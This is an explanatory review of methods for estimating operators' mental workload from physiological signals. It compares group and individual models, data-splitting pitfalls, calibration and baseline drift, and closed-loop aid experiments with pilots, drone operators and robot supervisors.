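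A person's response to the same load is likely to vary somewhat from day to day. *WAUC*, a database of workload recordings made during physical activity, lists sleep loss, illness, fatigue, anxiety, noise and temperature among the conditions that affect an operator's state. Stress can also change a signal separately from workload. In *EEG-based workload estimation across affective contexts*, participants did easy and hard n-back tasks with and without social stress. Among the 20 people with usable data, skin conductance was higher under stress, though the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.048).

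A change in resting level can be as large as the response to load. In the A320 simulator, average heart rate rose by 8 beats a minute from the easiest task to the hardest, and a fever of one degree Celsius can raise it by about as much. Suppose an operator's heart rate during calibration is 60 in quiet periods and 68 in busy ones, and the system sets the threshold at 64. If the operator comes to work with a mild fever, their heart rate may already be 68 in quiet periods, and the aid will stay on for the whole shift.

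## How well does a group model work on a person it has never seen?

The harm from these differences depends on how much less accurate a group model is for a new operator. Researchers estimate accuracy by training a model on part of their data and testing it on the rest, so the estimate depends on how they split the data.

### Four ways to divide the data

Suppose 20 people each do easy and hard versions of a task on two days, and software cuts the recordings into short windows. Researchers could hold back any of the following for the test:

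| Held back for the test | What is new to the model | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows | Only the moments between the training windows | Nobody who plans to use the system |
| A later session | The day | A control room that calibrates the system once for each controller |
| A different task | The task | A company whose operators' work will change |
| One participant at a time | The person | An airline whose pilots will use the system without calibration |

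The last method, leave-one-participant-out testing, suits a group model. With 20 participants, researchers train the model on 19, test it on the 20th, and repeat this until each person has been the test person once. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) used this method with 74 people to test the model for an adaptive virtual-reality training game, because new players would use it without calibration.

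Even this test can overstate how well a model would work in practice. The person left out has usually done the same task in the same laboratory with the same equipment as everyone else, whereas for an airline's pilots, the person, the day and often the task would all be new.

### Why random windows give high scores

When windows overlap, splitting them at random puts some of the same data in both the training and test sets. Suppose each window lasts four seconds, a new one starts every two seconds, and 90% of them go into training. Each window shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. For about 81% of the test windows, both neighbours are in the training set, so the model has already been trained on all the data in the test window.

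*Mental Workload Estimation using Wireless EEG Signals* (Adewale and Panoutsos, 2021) used windows of this length and spacing. Eight people wore a 14-electrode wireless headset during easy and hard versions of an n-back task and a mental addition task. Within a single session, a support vector machine distinguished 0-back from 2-back with 98.5% accuracy. But each person did each version in one five-minute block, so the training and test windows came from the same blocks.

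Training and testing on windows from the same block can inflate accuracy even when the windows do not overlap. Windows recorded close together are similar regardless of load, so a model can tell an easy block from a hard one by anything else that changed between them, such as the person's drowsiness, as with the Toulouse practice runs. White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, tested this with EEG recordings of emotion by giving random labels to half of the blocks. Accuracy under the usual splitting did not fall, even though many of the labels were now meaningless.

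Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, measured the effect in workload data. They took EEG recordings of 74 people from three n-back experiments, cut them into two-second windows without any overlap, and fitted individual models to tell two load levels apart. The classifier with the largest change gave these results:

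| How the researchers divided each person's data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on the first block, test on later ones | 65.9% |
| Hold back one whole block at a time | 69.8% |
| Hold back a tenth of the recording at a time | 81.8% |
| Shuffle all the windows, then hold back a tenth | 85.2% |

Extra training data explains little of this rise, since going from one training block to two added only about 4 percentage points. The inflation was smaller for a simpler classifier, which rose only from 59.4% to 66.0%. The classifier that did best with shuffled windows was not reliably better than the others when the researchers kept the windows in time order, and for the harder distinction it was worse than one of them. A designer who relied on random splitting could therefore choose the wrong method and overestimate how well it would work.

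White and Power found that holding back whole blocks sometimes underestimated accuracy instead, possibly because the models had learned peculiarities of the training blocks. True accuracy for a known operator may therefore lie between the results of the two kinds of test.

Random splitting is still common in small EEG studies. *Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (2026) describes its results as optimistic for this reason and calls a test on unseen people the essential next step.

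A setting that raises accuracy under random splitting can lower it on new people. Khan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification*, used fNIRS recordings of 38 people who drove through heavy rain at night in a simulator while doing an n-back task at three levels. Overlapping windows gave the highest accuracy under random splitting, but non-overlapping windows did better on unseen people. The best combination of settings reached 56% on unseen people, where guessing would give 33%. That figure is slightly inflated because it is the best of many combinations tried on the same data.

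### New people, new days and new tasks

Adewale and Panoutsos ran all the main tests on the same recordings, so their study is a useful comparison despite its size. They also tried domain adaptation, which adjusts a model using unlabelled data from the new person, session or task.

| Test | Task | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | n-back | 98.5% | not tested |
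| Same session | addition | 95.5% | not tested |
| One week later, 3 people | n-back | 63.0% | 80.5% |
| One week later, 3 people | addition | 57.6% | 76.6% |
| Unseen person | n-back | 60.4% | 74.4% |
| Unseen person | addition | 52.6% | 64.1% |
| Trained on n-back, tested on addition | addition | 52.0% | 68.6% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every row. On the n-back task, accuracy for unseen people had a standard deviation of 20.5 percentage points. With eight people, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 43% to 78%, so the unadapted group model may have been no better than guessing. The one-week results are even less certain because they come from three people.

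Estimating workload on a new task is difficult partly because "low" and "high" mean different amounts of effort in different tasks. On an effort scale from 0 to 150, participants rated the hard n-back task at 86 but the hard addition task at 73. Few researchers test their methods on new tasks. According to Bhagat Smith and Adams, most methods tried on new tasks were less than 80% accurate, and several of those that reached 80% distinguished only two levels of workload.

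### Predicting a rating instead of a class

*Psychophysiological Models of Cognitive States Can Be Operator-Agnostic* (Richardson, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts workload as a number from heart, breathing, skin and eye measurements. Ten people supervised a simulated life-support system for a space habitat and rated their workload after each of 15 trials of about a minute each. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in the ratings it was fitted to (an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.65).

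To test the model on new people, the researchers refitted its weights ten times, leaving out one participant each time. If $y_k$ is a rating, $\hat{y}_k$ the prediction from a model fitted without that person, and $\bar{y}$ the average rating, the result is

$$Q^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_k (y_k-\hat{y}_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k-\bar{y})^2}$$

A $Q^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average rating every time. The workload model scored 0.45, so its typical error was about 74% ($\sqrt{0.55}$) of the error from always predicting the average. $Q^2$ was 0.54 when the researchers left out single trials instead of whole people, so part of the error came from the person being new to the model.

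Adding personal information from a demographic questionnaire, a score for complacency about automation and a reaction-time test improved the results only slightly. The fit rose from 0.65 to 0.66, and $Q^2$ for left-out people rose from 0.45 to 0.48. Richardson and colleagues see this as good news, because operators may not want to share such details when their careers depend on their performance. But the study had only ten people, so it could have missed a larger benefit.

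The 0.45 is probably too high. The researchers chose the model's 24 predictors using data from all ten people, including the person they later left out. They also rejected any model whose $Q^2$ was more than 0.2 below its fit. The reported gap is exactly 0.20, the largest this rule allowed, so it is not an independent measure of how much accuracy drops on a new person.

The rule can also pass a model that has learned nothing. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, applied the same rule to models of how well 31 people understood what was happening in the MATB. When they shuffled the scores at random, their procedure produced a model that passed about three-quarters of the time. On data kept out of every step, including the choice of predictors, the shuffled models did worse than predicting the average. Models trained on the real scores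 reached a $Q^2$ of 0.36 for overall awareness. But everyone contributed data to both training and testing, so this result doesn't show how well the models work on unseen people.

### Pretrained models on unseen pilots

Pretraining on large collections of EEG might help a model work on new people, because the network has already processed signals from many brains. In *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs*, Shama, Emmanouilidou and Tashev (2026) tested two pretrained networks on recordings from a virtual-reality flight simulator. The 30 participants, most of them new to flying or to virtual reality, trained over five days. The researchers reserved the last five people for choosing settings and testing, and never trained a network on any of these five while using that person for either purpose.

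In the main comparison, estimates from the better of the two pretrained networks correlated with the load score at 0.28. A smaller network that used ordinary EEG band power reached 0.30. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the score. The score was also an indirect measure of workload that software calculated from flight data, task difficulty and the participant's skill.

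Increasing the training group from 11 people to 25 improved both pretrained models, even though the added recordings came from headsets with different electrode layouts.

### What an average hides

Suppose an estimator is 90% accurate for six operators and 52.5% accurate for the other four. Its average accuracy is 75%, the same as if it were 75% accurate for everyone, but for those four operators it is hardly better than tossing a coin. Bhagat Smith and Adams therefore count a method as generalising across people only if it is more than 80% accurate for every individual.

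A group model's accuracy can vary widely from person to person. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) reports leave-one-participant-out results for a model that detected stress from wearable sensors in 21 people. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model averaged 70%, but ranged from 51% for one person to 98% for another. If the scores followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, about one person in five would be below 60%. The model detected stress rather than workload, and some of the spread must be luck because each person's recording is limited. Still, a buyer who saw only the average would not know that the model was barely more accurate than guessing for at least one person.

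*Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) tested models on three sets of wearable recordings and also found that accuracy varied widely from person to person in all three. Average accuracy on people outside the training data was about 71% for stress and exercise, 63% for exam performance and 50% for cognitive load. These averages are not directly comparable because the tasks differed.

Accuracy still varies between people when each person has an individual model. In *Decoding Working-Memory Load During n-Back Task Performance from High Channel NIRS Data* (2023), the best individual models averaged 71.5% on a two-way choice, with a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points. Evidently, some people's signals carry little usable information about load, or the sensors pick it up badly.

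### When pooled data can win

*fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of group and individual models. It tested ten kinds of classifier on 23 fNIRS tasks with 375 people in total. In seven of the tasks, the classifiers had to distinguish between n-back levels or between mental arithmetic and rest. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier of each type and the number of examples each person provided at each load level.

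| Task | People | Examples per person at each level | Best group model, unseen people | Best individual model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-back, 4 levels | 68 | 4 | 34.5% | 29.4% | 25% |
| n-back, 3 levels | 26 | 9 | 49.0% | 49.4% | 33% |
| n-back, 3 levels | 10 | 10 | 47.5% | 48.1% | 33% |
| Arithmetic or rest | 8 | about 22 | 87.0% | 98.6% | 50% |
| Arithmetic or rest | 29 | 30 | 69.7% | 84.2% | 50% |
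| Arithmetic or rest | 12 | 30 | 70.2% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Arithmetic or rest | 18 | 30 | 68.3% | 78.5% | 50% |

Group models won where each person had provided very little data, roughly tied where there was a little more, and lost by 10 to 15 percentage points where there was plenty. A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose an estimator has to know how much a signal rises when load goes from low to high. An individual model estimates the rise from *n* readings at each level. If each reading has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the estimated rise has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A group model uses the average rise of many people. Its error for a new operator is the distance between that operator's true rise and the average, which has a standard deviation *s* across people. The group model is usually closer when

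$$s < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n < \frac{2\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 and *s* is 0.5, the individual and group models are equally good at eight readings per level. With four readings, the individual model's typical error is 0.71, against 0.5 for the group model. With 30 readings, the individual model's error is 0.26. Overlapping windows do not count as separate readings. Recruiting more people makes the group average more precise but does not reduce *s*, so the group model's error eventually stops falling.

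The rows differ in more than the amount of data. Telling arithmetic from rest is a different problem from telling n-back levels apart, and the 68-person recordings had only four measurement channels. In the ten-person dataset, the tie depended on one classifier, since no other group model exceeded 37.2%. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo also shuffled each person's examples before testing the individual models, which may have inflated those scores.

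The study by Vogl and colleagues is at the other extreme, with hours of recordings from each of three people. The 13% advantage it reports for individual models is in percentage points. When the models predicted which of ten taskload levels a person was working at, the best individual models averaged 65.1% accuracy and the best combined model reached 51.2%, a gap of 13.9 points. When they predicted the person's own workload ratings using every feature, the individual models averaged 63.6% and the combined models 50.6%, a gap of 13.0 points. In relative terms, the individual models were right about a quarter more often.

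This gap does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a group model on a new operator, because the combined model was trained on the same three people it was tested on. A model trained on two of them and tested on the third might well have done worse. The researchers also split windows of about 12 seconds 80/20 into training and test sets, and they do not describe keeping windows from the same five-minute trial in the same set. Each trial had only one taskload level and one rating, so both the individual and the combined models could have gained accuracy by picking up features of the trial itself. It is unknown how much this affected the gap, or whether it widened or narrowed it.

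## How can a model be fitted to one operator?

Fitting a model to one operator can take anything from a few minutes of rest to hours of work under known conditions. The table lists the main methods, roughly in order of how much of the operator's own data they need.

| Method | What the operator provides | What still comes from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a resting baseline | A few minutes at rest | The expected response to load, the weights and the threshold |
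| Setting a personal threshold | Work at known low and high load | The weights |
| Choosing personal features | The same, with many sensors | The scale for judging a change |
| Adapting a group model | Ordinary work, without labels | The link between signals and load |
| Partial pooling | Some labelled readings | The starting values |
| Training from scratch | Many labelled readings at every level | Only the choice of sensors and type of model |

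Adapting a group model may take more recording than setting a threshold, but it is easier for the operator because nobody has to set up a known level of workload.

### Resting baselines and personal thresholds

The usual baseline correction standardises each feature using the operator's own average and standard deviation at rest. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating distribution shifts for predicting cross-subject generalization in electroencephalography-based mental workload assessment*, found that this does not always help. They used EEG from 18 people in the WAUC database who did easy and hard versions of the MATB while exercising. They tested group models on people whose data had not been used in training, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

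| How the researchers scaled each person's features | Treadmill, 9 people | Bike, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 64.9% | 54.1% |
| Baseline at rest with eyes closed | 63.7% | 54.8% |
| Baseline while exercising, with no mental task | 60.0% | 54.7% |
| Average and spread of the person's whole task recording | 70.8% | 56.7% |

Closing the eyes usually raises alpha power by an amount that varies between people, which may be why the first baseline did not help. The last method did best, but each person had spent equal time on easy and hard work, so the average fell midway between the two. That balance is not guaranteed in live use. Even this method made the estimates worse for three of the nine people on the treadmill. Accuracy rose from 70% to 97% for one person and fell from 76% to 59% for another.

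Even after subtracting each operator's baseline, operators differ in how strongly they respond to load. Suppose overload raises one operator's heart rate by 6 beats a minute above rest and another's by 20. With a shared threshold of 7 beats above rest, the first operator never gets aid, and the second gets it about a third of the way to overload. Thresholds set at half of each operator's own rise, 3 and 10 beats, would suit both. Setting them requires recordings of each operator at both low and high load. These thresholds would not help an operator whose heart rate falls under load.

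### Choosing each operator's own signals

Fitting a model to one operator can also mean choosing which signals go into the score, which a personal threshold does not change. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop* describes an algorithm that triggered aid for robot operators. It selects signals separately for each person from 26 measures of brain activity, heartbeat, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, and eye behaviour. Its developers used data from people supervising a simulated ground robot, who did one detection task in the easy condition and two at once in the hard one.

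It first standardises every measure, then calculates how much each one changed between the operator's easy and hard tasks. Any measure that changed by at least 0.5 standard deviations becomes one of that operator's markers. During new work, the algorithm compares current readings with the easy task again. If *k* of the operator's *m* markers show the same large change as before, the workload index is

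$$I = \frac{k}{m}$$

The changes below, in standard deviations, are invented for one operator.

| Measure | Easy to hard task | Marker? | Easy task to now | Same change again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate variability | −0.9 | yes | −0.7 | yes |
| Gap between heartbeats | −0.6 | yes | −0.8 | yes |
| Frontal theta power | +0.7 | yes | +0.2 | no |
| Blood flow, left side | +0.5 | yes | +0.6 | yes |
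| Pupil diameter | +0.2 | no | +1.1 | ignored |

Three of the four markers have shifted again, so the index is 0.75. If only one had shifted, it would be 0.25. The developers replayed their recordings in two-minute windows, updated every 30 seconds, and chose a threshold of 0.62, so this operator would get aid at 0.75.

The 0.62 threshold is strict. The median index value under genuine high load was 0.57, so at least half of those values must have fallen below the threshold. False activations should be rarer, since 90% of the values calculated from random numbers were below 0.50. But random numbers are an easier test than data from a real operator who is startled or tired.

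The standardisation uses data from the whole group, so the individual model still depends on group norms. If heart rate has a standard deviation of 12 beats a minute across the group, for example, a change has to reach 6 beats to count. The model would then leave out heart rate for an operator whose rate rises by 5 beats every time the work gets harder, but include it for one whose rate happened to rise by 7 on the day. A better criterion would be how consistently a signal responds within one person, but measuring that takes repeated sessions.

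Screening many measures on one pair of recordings also produces false markers. If random error alone gives each measured change a standard deviation of 0.5, a measure that does not respond to load has a 32% chance of qualifying as a marker. If none of the 26 measures responded to load, about eight would still qualify.

The algorithm worked on a second group of people with slightly different tasks, as long as high load again meant doing two tasks at once. It did less well when the experimenters raised the load by making events more frequent. An operator's markers may therefore apply only to the kind of load used in the calibration session.

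### Adapting a group model without labels

Domain adaptation needs only unlabelled recordings from the new operator, and it raised accuracy on unseen people in the study by Adewale and Panoutsos. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) contrasts it with domain generalisation, which tries to build a group model that needs no data from the new operator.

A common form of adaptation transforms the new operator's signals until their overall distribution resembles the group's. Albuquerque and colleagues use a result from learning theory to explain when this can fail. In simplified form, it limits the error rate on a new person:

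$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{group}} + d + m$$

$R_{\text{group}}$ is the model's error rate on the people it learned from, and *d* is the difference between their signals and the new person's, regardless of load. *m* measures how often the same signals would correspond to a different load in the new person. This kind of adaptation reduces *d*, but when *m* is large, reducing *d* can make the estimates worse.

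Suppose standardised theta power is −1 under low load and +1 under high load in the group, but the other way round in a new operator. If both load levels are equally common, the operator's distribution of theta power is identical to the group's. The adaptation therefore changes nothing, and the group model is wrong every time. Detecting the reversal would require labelled data.

Adaptation can also fail if the new recording contains a different mix of workload levels from the group's data. If half of the group's data were high load and the operator's recording comes from a quiet night shift, matching the two distributions would lead the model to classify about half of that shift as high load.

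Albuquerque and colleagues estimated *m* by training a simple classifier on each person's data and testing it on data from each of the others. The link between signals and load varied more among the cyclists, and the group models were less accurate for them. However, classifiers trained and tested on the same cyclist were also less accurate, so noisier signals could explain both results.

### Partial pooling

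Partial pooling combines the operator's own data with the group's, and gives the operator's data more weight as they accumulate. Suppose an operator has *n* readings with an average of $\bar{y}$, and the group average is $\mu$. Single readings vary around the operator's true value with standard deviation $\sigma$, and true values vary between people with standard deviation *s*. The estimate of the operator's true value is

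$$\hat{y} = w\,\bar{y} + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{n/\sigma^2}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2} = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/s^2}$$

Suppose a hard task raises heart rate by 8 beats a minute in the average person, with *s* = 4 and $\sigma$ = 8. One operator's measured rises average only 2 beats. If that average stays the same as readings accumulate, the estimate moves as follows:

| Readings from this operator | Weight on own data | Estimated rise |
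|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Lecture notes from the University of Toronto explain that with no readings from the operator, the estimate relies entirely on the group average. With four readings, the operator's own average and the group average each have a typical error of 4 beats, and combining them reduces this to 2.8. If the assumptions hold, partial pooling therefore avoids a sudden switch from a group model to an individual one, and is more accurate on average than either.

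Blending an operator's own readings with the group average helps least when the group model fits that operator worst. If an operator's heart rate falls by 4 beats under load, the estimate after four readings is still a rise of 2, and it shows a fall only after more than eight. Readings from the same session also share that day's drift, so 16 of them carry less information than the formula assumes.

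Fine-tuning applies a similar idea to neural networks by adjusting the group model's weights using labelled examples from the new person. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, a 2026 paper, warns that fine-tuning is prone to overfitting when there are very few examples. Its method instead derives a profile of the person from unlabelled recordings.

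### Training from scratch

An individual model trained from scratch avoids the group's assumptions but needs labelled data at every level of workload. Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) measured how much labelled data is needed in *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*. They filmed 72 people with a webcam during the MATB at three levels of difficulty and tracked movements of the head, eyes and mouth. A group model identified the difficulty level correctly 43% of the time for people it had not been trained on, compared with 33% for guessing.

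Individual models reached 50% accuracy with two one-minute training windows per level and 73% with eleven, and accuracy was still rising. Some of the improvement may be artificial, because neighbouring windows overlapped by half and larger training sets would have shared more data with the test windows. Even with eleven windows, accuracy ranged from 23% to 98% between people.

The researchers also trained models on accuracy and reaction times in the task. With eleven windows, the individual models reached only 51%, about the same as a group model using the same data. Whether it is worthwhile to fit a model to one person therefore depends on the signal. People's faces moved in different ways under load, but their accuracy and reaction times varied with load in much the same way.

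### A fitted model in a helicopter simulator

*Real-Time Pilot Mental Workload Prediction Through the Fusion of Psychophysiological Signals* (Masters, 2023) describes a study at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich that combined several of these methods. Ten military helicopter pilots and ten students each flew two simulated missions of 20 to 30 minutes. The system recorded forehead blood oxygen, heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements.

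Before each mission, participants sat through a four-minute baseline outside the cockpit, because Masters expected that sitting inside it would already make them tense. The system used the lowest and highest baseline values of each feature to put it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

It updated both limits during the flight. Suppose a pilot's heart rate ranged from 60 to 70 during the baseline. A reading of 70 at take-off would score 1. If the heart rate later reached 100, a reading of 70 would score 0.25 for the rest of the flight.

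In the first mission, the software estimated workload using default weights from a student researcher who was not a participant. Participants then watched a replay showing the cockpit displays and where they had been looking, and rated their workload from moment to moment. The software fitted a linear model to these ratings and used it to estimate workload live during the second mission.

Personal weights brought no visible improvement. After Masters corrected recording faults in five of the 40 flights, the correlation between estimates and ratings averaged 0.34 in the first mission and 0.32 in the second. It rose from 0.40 to 0.61 for one pilot but went from −0.19 to −0.33 for another, meaning that this pilot's higher estimates tended to go with lower ratings.

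Masters offers two explanations. Weights fitted to one mission may not have suited the other, because the first included flying through a narrow canyon in bad weather, while the second required the pilots to direct drones from a touchscreen and hold their altitude. The ratings may also have been unreliable. After seeing the system's estimates, 16 of the 20 participants changed their ratings for at least one mission to bring them closer to the estimates. The comparison is also weak because Masters did not compare both sets of weights on the same flight. If the second mission was harder to predict, that could have hidden a benefit.

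The system also gave spoken warnings when the estimate exceeded 0.8, suggesting a deep breath and a radio call for help if needed. Eight participants received a total of 58 warnings, and on average the estimate fell within seconds. Masters attributes this to participants calming themselves. However, some of the fall may be chance, as with the index in Toulouse, and a deep breath directly changes breathing and heartbeat even if workload stays the same.

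### What a calibration session costs

*Overcoming the BCI Calibration Bottleneck* (2026) puts recalibration for a new user at 30 to 60 minutes in systems that recognise imagined movements from EEG. If a workload system took half an hour to calibrate, calibrating it once for each of 200 controllers would take 100 hours of staff time. If each controller worked 200 shifts a year and the system were recalibrated before every shift, it would take 20,000 hours a year.

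The session must also resemble the work. When Sale and colleagues trained individual models only on two-minute practice blocks recorded before the main task, accuracy was 37%, compared with 43% for the group model. Adding the practice data to data from the main task lowered accuracy by almost 3 percentage points. Das and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which a model tested on the people it was trained on was 95% accurate at the difficulty level used in training, 72% at another level and 54% on another task.

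A fault during calibration affects later estimates. In the helicopter experiment, the system failed to calculate one student's rate of rapid eye movements for much of the first mission. The model was fitted to the remaining data, and its live estimates in the second mission had a correlation of −0.14 with the student's ratings. When Masters recovered the missing data and refitted the model, the correlation was 0.39.

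Even a faultless recording can be too short to fit all of a model's weights. In the second helicopter mission, the combined estimates had an average correlation of about 0.35 with the ratings. A single feature, the variation in deoxygenated haemoglobin across the forehead, averaged −0.39, so it tracked the ratings at least as closely. Masters identified this feature after seeing the results, which inflates its correlation. Still, the comparison suggests that one mission did not provide enough data to work out how to combine so many features.

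### Drift and moving baselines

A calibration may also stop being valid from one day to the next. *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation* (Roy, Hinss and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest devoted to this problem. Refitting the electrodes may not be the main cause. In *Electrode replacement does not affect classification accuracy in dual-session use*, Estepp and Christensen (2015) found that replacing the electrodes between two sessions did not make workload classification less accurate.

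There is little evidence that personal settings last. *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* (2026) reports that a few labelled examples helped a model recognise which task a person was doing, especially if the examples came from that person, but cautions that this may not hold across sessions or days. *Do Personal Adapters Carry Over Across Sessions?* (2026) notes that earlier work on imagined movements found a benefit from adapting a model on the same day but did not separately test whether personal settings still help later.

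One remedy is to keep updating the baseline. *EDAPT* (2025), a method for brain-computer interfaces, does this with a moving average of the relationships between EEG channels. For a single signal $x_t$, the same rule gives the baseline

$$b_t = \beta\,b_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,x_t$$

where $\beta$ is a number just below 1. EDAPT also corrects its weights after each trial using the right answer, which an operator at work cannot supply.

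A moving baseline can absorb the change the system is meant to detect. Suppose the system updates the baseline every minute with $\beta$ = 0.98 and gives aid when the signal is more than 0.5 units above it. If overload raises the signal by 1 unit and keeps it there, the gap shrinks to half a unit in about 34 minutes. The aid then switches off, although the operator is still overloaded.

Fatigue is even harder to detect because it builds slowly. If it raises the signal by 0.1 units an hour, the signal rises 0.6 units over a six-hour shift but never exceeds the continuously updated baseline by more than about 0.08. Vogl warns that continuous updating can make such deterioration look normal, and argues that a system must distinguish a justified recalibration from a real change in the operator. The signal alone may not be enough to tell them apart, because a loosening sensor and a tiring operator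 can produce the same slow rise.

*Cross-subject EEG driving fatigue detection* instead compares each driver with a fixed personal reference recorded early on. Fatigue that develops later cannot alter this reference, but the reference also cannot correct for sensor drift. If the driver is already tired at the start, the reference will include that fatigue.

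## Does setting the trigger for each individual improve performance?

A calibration session is worthwhile only if the operator then does the job better. A more accurate workload estimate does not guarantee this, because the aid may still come too late or help with the wrong part of the task. Testing whether performance improves requires running the closed loop sometimes with settings made for the individual and sometimes with settings made for the group.

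Wilson and Russell (2007) came closest to such a test. A neural network monitored drone operators' bodily signals and triggered aid when it detected high workload. The researchers set task difficulty separately for each operator in one condition and used the group's mean difficulty in another. They also tested aid given at random times. Triggered aid improved performance at both difficulty settings, but more at the individual one, and it helped more than randomly timed aid. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a 2016 paper on drone operators, cites this as evidence that customising automation and difficulty to the individual has more potential than using group averages.

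However, the individual and group conditions differed in task difficulty. The comparison was not between a workload model trained on the operator and one trained on other people. Difficulty alone can change how much the aid appears to help, even when the trigger works equally well for everyone.

Suppose three operators need 40, 60 and 80 seconds to find the targets in an image before a drone arrives. The aid slows the drone by 25%, which gives them a third more time. Without the aid, everyone has 50 seconds at the group difficulty, while at the individual difficulty each operator has five-sixths of the time they need.

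| Time the operator needs | Group difficulty, without and with aid | Individual difficulty, without and with aid |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 50 and 67 seconds: succeeds both times | 33 and 44 seconds: succeeds only with aid |
| 60 seconds | 50 and 67 seconds: succeeds only with aid | 50 and 67 seconds: succeeds only with aid |
| 80 seconds | 50 and 67 seconds: fails both times | 67 and 89 seconds: succeeds only with aid |

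At the group difficulty, the aid makes a difference to only one of the three operators, because the fastest does not need it and the slowest needs more help than it provides. At the individual difficulty, it makes a difference to all three. A larger gain at the individual difficulty is therefore good evidence that aid works best near the limit of a person's capacity, but weak evidence that a group model would trigger it at the wrong time.

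### Six drone operators

Russell (2005) used this kind of loop in a precursor to the 2007 experiment, reported in *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*. Russell trained seven people to manage simulated attack drones and analysed the results of six, because one could not handle both parts of the task. The operators had to find six targets in each radar image, seeing only part of the image at a time, and mark them before the drone reached its weapon release point. They also had to remember which drone had developed which fault and choose the right repair.

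Each operator's model was a neural network trained on five of that operator's own runs. When the network detected high workload, the drone the operator was dealing with slowed by 25%. It returned to its earlier speed when the estimate fell. For the random condition, Russell kept the number and length of the aided periods but moved them to random points in the run. This resembles a yoked control, except that the schedule came from the same operator's workload.

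| Result with hard images | No aid | Triggered aid | Random aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon releases missed | 12 of 48 (25%) | 2 of 24 (8%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Targets found | 197 of 288 (68%) | 127 of 144 (88%) | 97 of 144 (67%) |
| Other objects wrongly marked | 6 of 291 (2%) | 7 of 148 (5%) | 11 of 151 (7%) |

Operators also rated their workload lower with triggered aid than with no aid or random aid. With easy images, they found 95% of the targets without help, so the aid had almost nothing to improve. Their performance on the fault task did not improve in any condition, and Russell concluded that aid has to match the task it is meant to support.

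The evidence for fewer missed releases is weaker than Russell suggests. The dissertation reports *p* values of 0.0006 or less for triggered aid against each alternative, but a standard comparison of the proportions in the table gives about 0.1 in both cases. Even that comparison treats all the images as independent, although only six people worked on them. The increase in targets found is more convincing because it rests on many more observations, but these come from the same six people.

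The networks classified about 96% of samples correctly when Russell drew the test samples at random from the training runs, but only 69.5% during the live runs. Random splitting may explain much of this drop, as it did in the EEG studies that compared ways of dividing the data. The estimate also jumped between high and low while operators worked on hard images. Still, the aid came on at useful moments often enough for operators to find more targets.

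A much simpler trigger might have worked as well. In the hard runs, Russell labelled workload as high exactly when an image was open, so a rule that slowed the drone whenever a hard image opened would have matched those labels perfectly, without any sensors. Random aid often came while the drones were cruising towards their targets, when extra time was of little use. The experiment therefore shows that the timing of aid matters, but not that it has to be based on bodily signals. Every operator had an individual model, so the experiment also provides no evidence about how well a group model would have worked.

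### Sixty-two students and a robot

*Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system* (Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2018) used the marker algorithm, which selects each person's most responsive signals, to trigger aid in real time. Sixty-two psychology students supervised a simulated ground robot on patrol. In the single task, they watched a map and reported whether icons had appeared, disappeared or moved. In the dual task, they also had to click on enemy soldiers and armed civilians in a video from the robot.

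Each student began with five minutes of the single task and five of the dual task, in either order. The software took less than two minutes to choose the student's markers from these recordings. The student then completed two 15-minute scenarios, also in either order. One was the single task throughout, and the other switched from the single task to the dual task after five minutes.

The system calculated the workload index from the last two minutes of data and updated it every 30 seconds. Because the windows overlapped, three readings in a row covered only three minutes of data. Three high readings in a row triggered the aid, a beep each time an icon changed. The aid then stayed on until the end of the scenario. If a student had not triggered the aid by minute 10, the system turned it on for the last five minutes.

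The aided scores below come from the first five minutes after the beeps began. The unaided scores come from the initial dual-task run.

| Dual-task result | Triggered aid, 15 students: before and with aid | Imposed aid, 47 students: before and with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Changes correctly reported | 38.8% and 55.9% | 43.7% and 52.2% |
| Changes noticed but misclassified | 7.4% and 11.9% | 7.8% and 12.6% |
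| Average response time | 1.68 and 1.52 seconds | 1.57 and 1.53 seconds |
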